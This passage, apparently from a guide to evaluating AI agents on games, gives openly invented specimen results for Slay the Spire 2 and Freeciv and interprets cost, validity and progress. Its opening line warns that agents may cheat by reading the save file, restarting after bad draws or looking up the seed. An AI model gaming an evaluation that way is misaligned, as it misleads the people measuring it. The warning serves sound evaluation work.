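Evaluators should check whether agents read the save file, restart after a bad draw or look up the seed. Before paying for the remaining runs, evaluators should also read a few complete trial runs, including the best and the worst, to make sure that the model receives the information it should.

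### A specimen results table

These invented results for Slay the Spire 2 cover 40 seeds with two runs each, except for the human player, who played only ten games. The ± figures are 95 percent intervals that account for the seeds. Costs and steps are averages.

| Player | Mean floor (median) | Wins | Valid, first attempt | Steps | Cost per 100 steps | Cost per run | Stopped at limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
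| Random moves | 4 ± 1 (3) | 0% | 100% | 60 | – | – | 0% |
| Script | 14 ± 2 (17) | 0% | 100% | 250 | – | – | 0% |
| Novice person | 24 ± 9 (17) | 10% | 99% | 520 | – | – | 0% |
| Agent A | 34 ± 4 (33) | 25% | 97% | 500 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0% |
| Agent B | 33 ± 4 (33) | 24% | 72% | 700 | $2.00 | $14.00 | 1% |
| Agent C | 9 ± 2 (8) | 0% | 99% | 1,600 | $0.50 | $8.00 | 70% |
| Agent D | 15 ± 2 (17) | 0% | 96% | 260 | $1.00 | $2.60 | 0% |
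| Agent E | 35 ± 4 (33) | 10% | 96% | 550 | $4.00 | $22.00 | 0% |

Agent C has a high rate of valid actions but makes little progress. Since 70 percent of its runs reach the limit, it probably keeps sending valid commands that achieve nothing. It has the lowest cost per 100 steps, but agent D gets further at a third of the cost per run.

Agent B has low validity and high progression. It plays about as well as agent A but wastes many steps on rejected commands. Simpler commands or clearer error messages might bring its cost down to A's.

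Agent D has a high rate of valid actions and costs little to run, but its median run ends at the first boss, as the script's does. There is therefore no evidence that the model adds anything at this difficulty.

Agent E reaches about the same floor as A but wins 8 of 80 games, compared with A's 20. E may be building decks that survive ordinary fights but fail against the last bosses. On a plot of wins against cost, A dominates E. On a plot of floors against cost it does not, because E's average is one floor higher, but that difference is well within the margin of error. The novice's ten games are too few to show how either agent compares with people.

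The Freeciv table needs different columns. The last one gives the average score at turn 120 after the built-in player has continued each position.

| Player | Turns survived | Valid, first attempt | Score, turn 30 | Score, turn 60 | Score, turn 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends every turn | 60 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 14 ± 2 |
| Built-in player | 60 | 100% | 8 | 18 | 45 ± 3 |
| Agent F | 60 | 95% | 10 | 21 | 36 ± 3 |
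| Agent G | 60 | 88% | 7 | 17 | 43 ± 3 |

The player that only ends turns has perfect validity and survives as long as the others, so validity and survival are weak measures of skill here. Agent F is ahead at turn 60, but the built-in player gets better results when it continues from agent G's positions, probably because G invested more in growth. The built-in player may use those positions better than G would, so the evaluator should let both agents play some of their own games to turn 120 before ranking G first.
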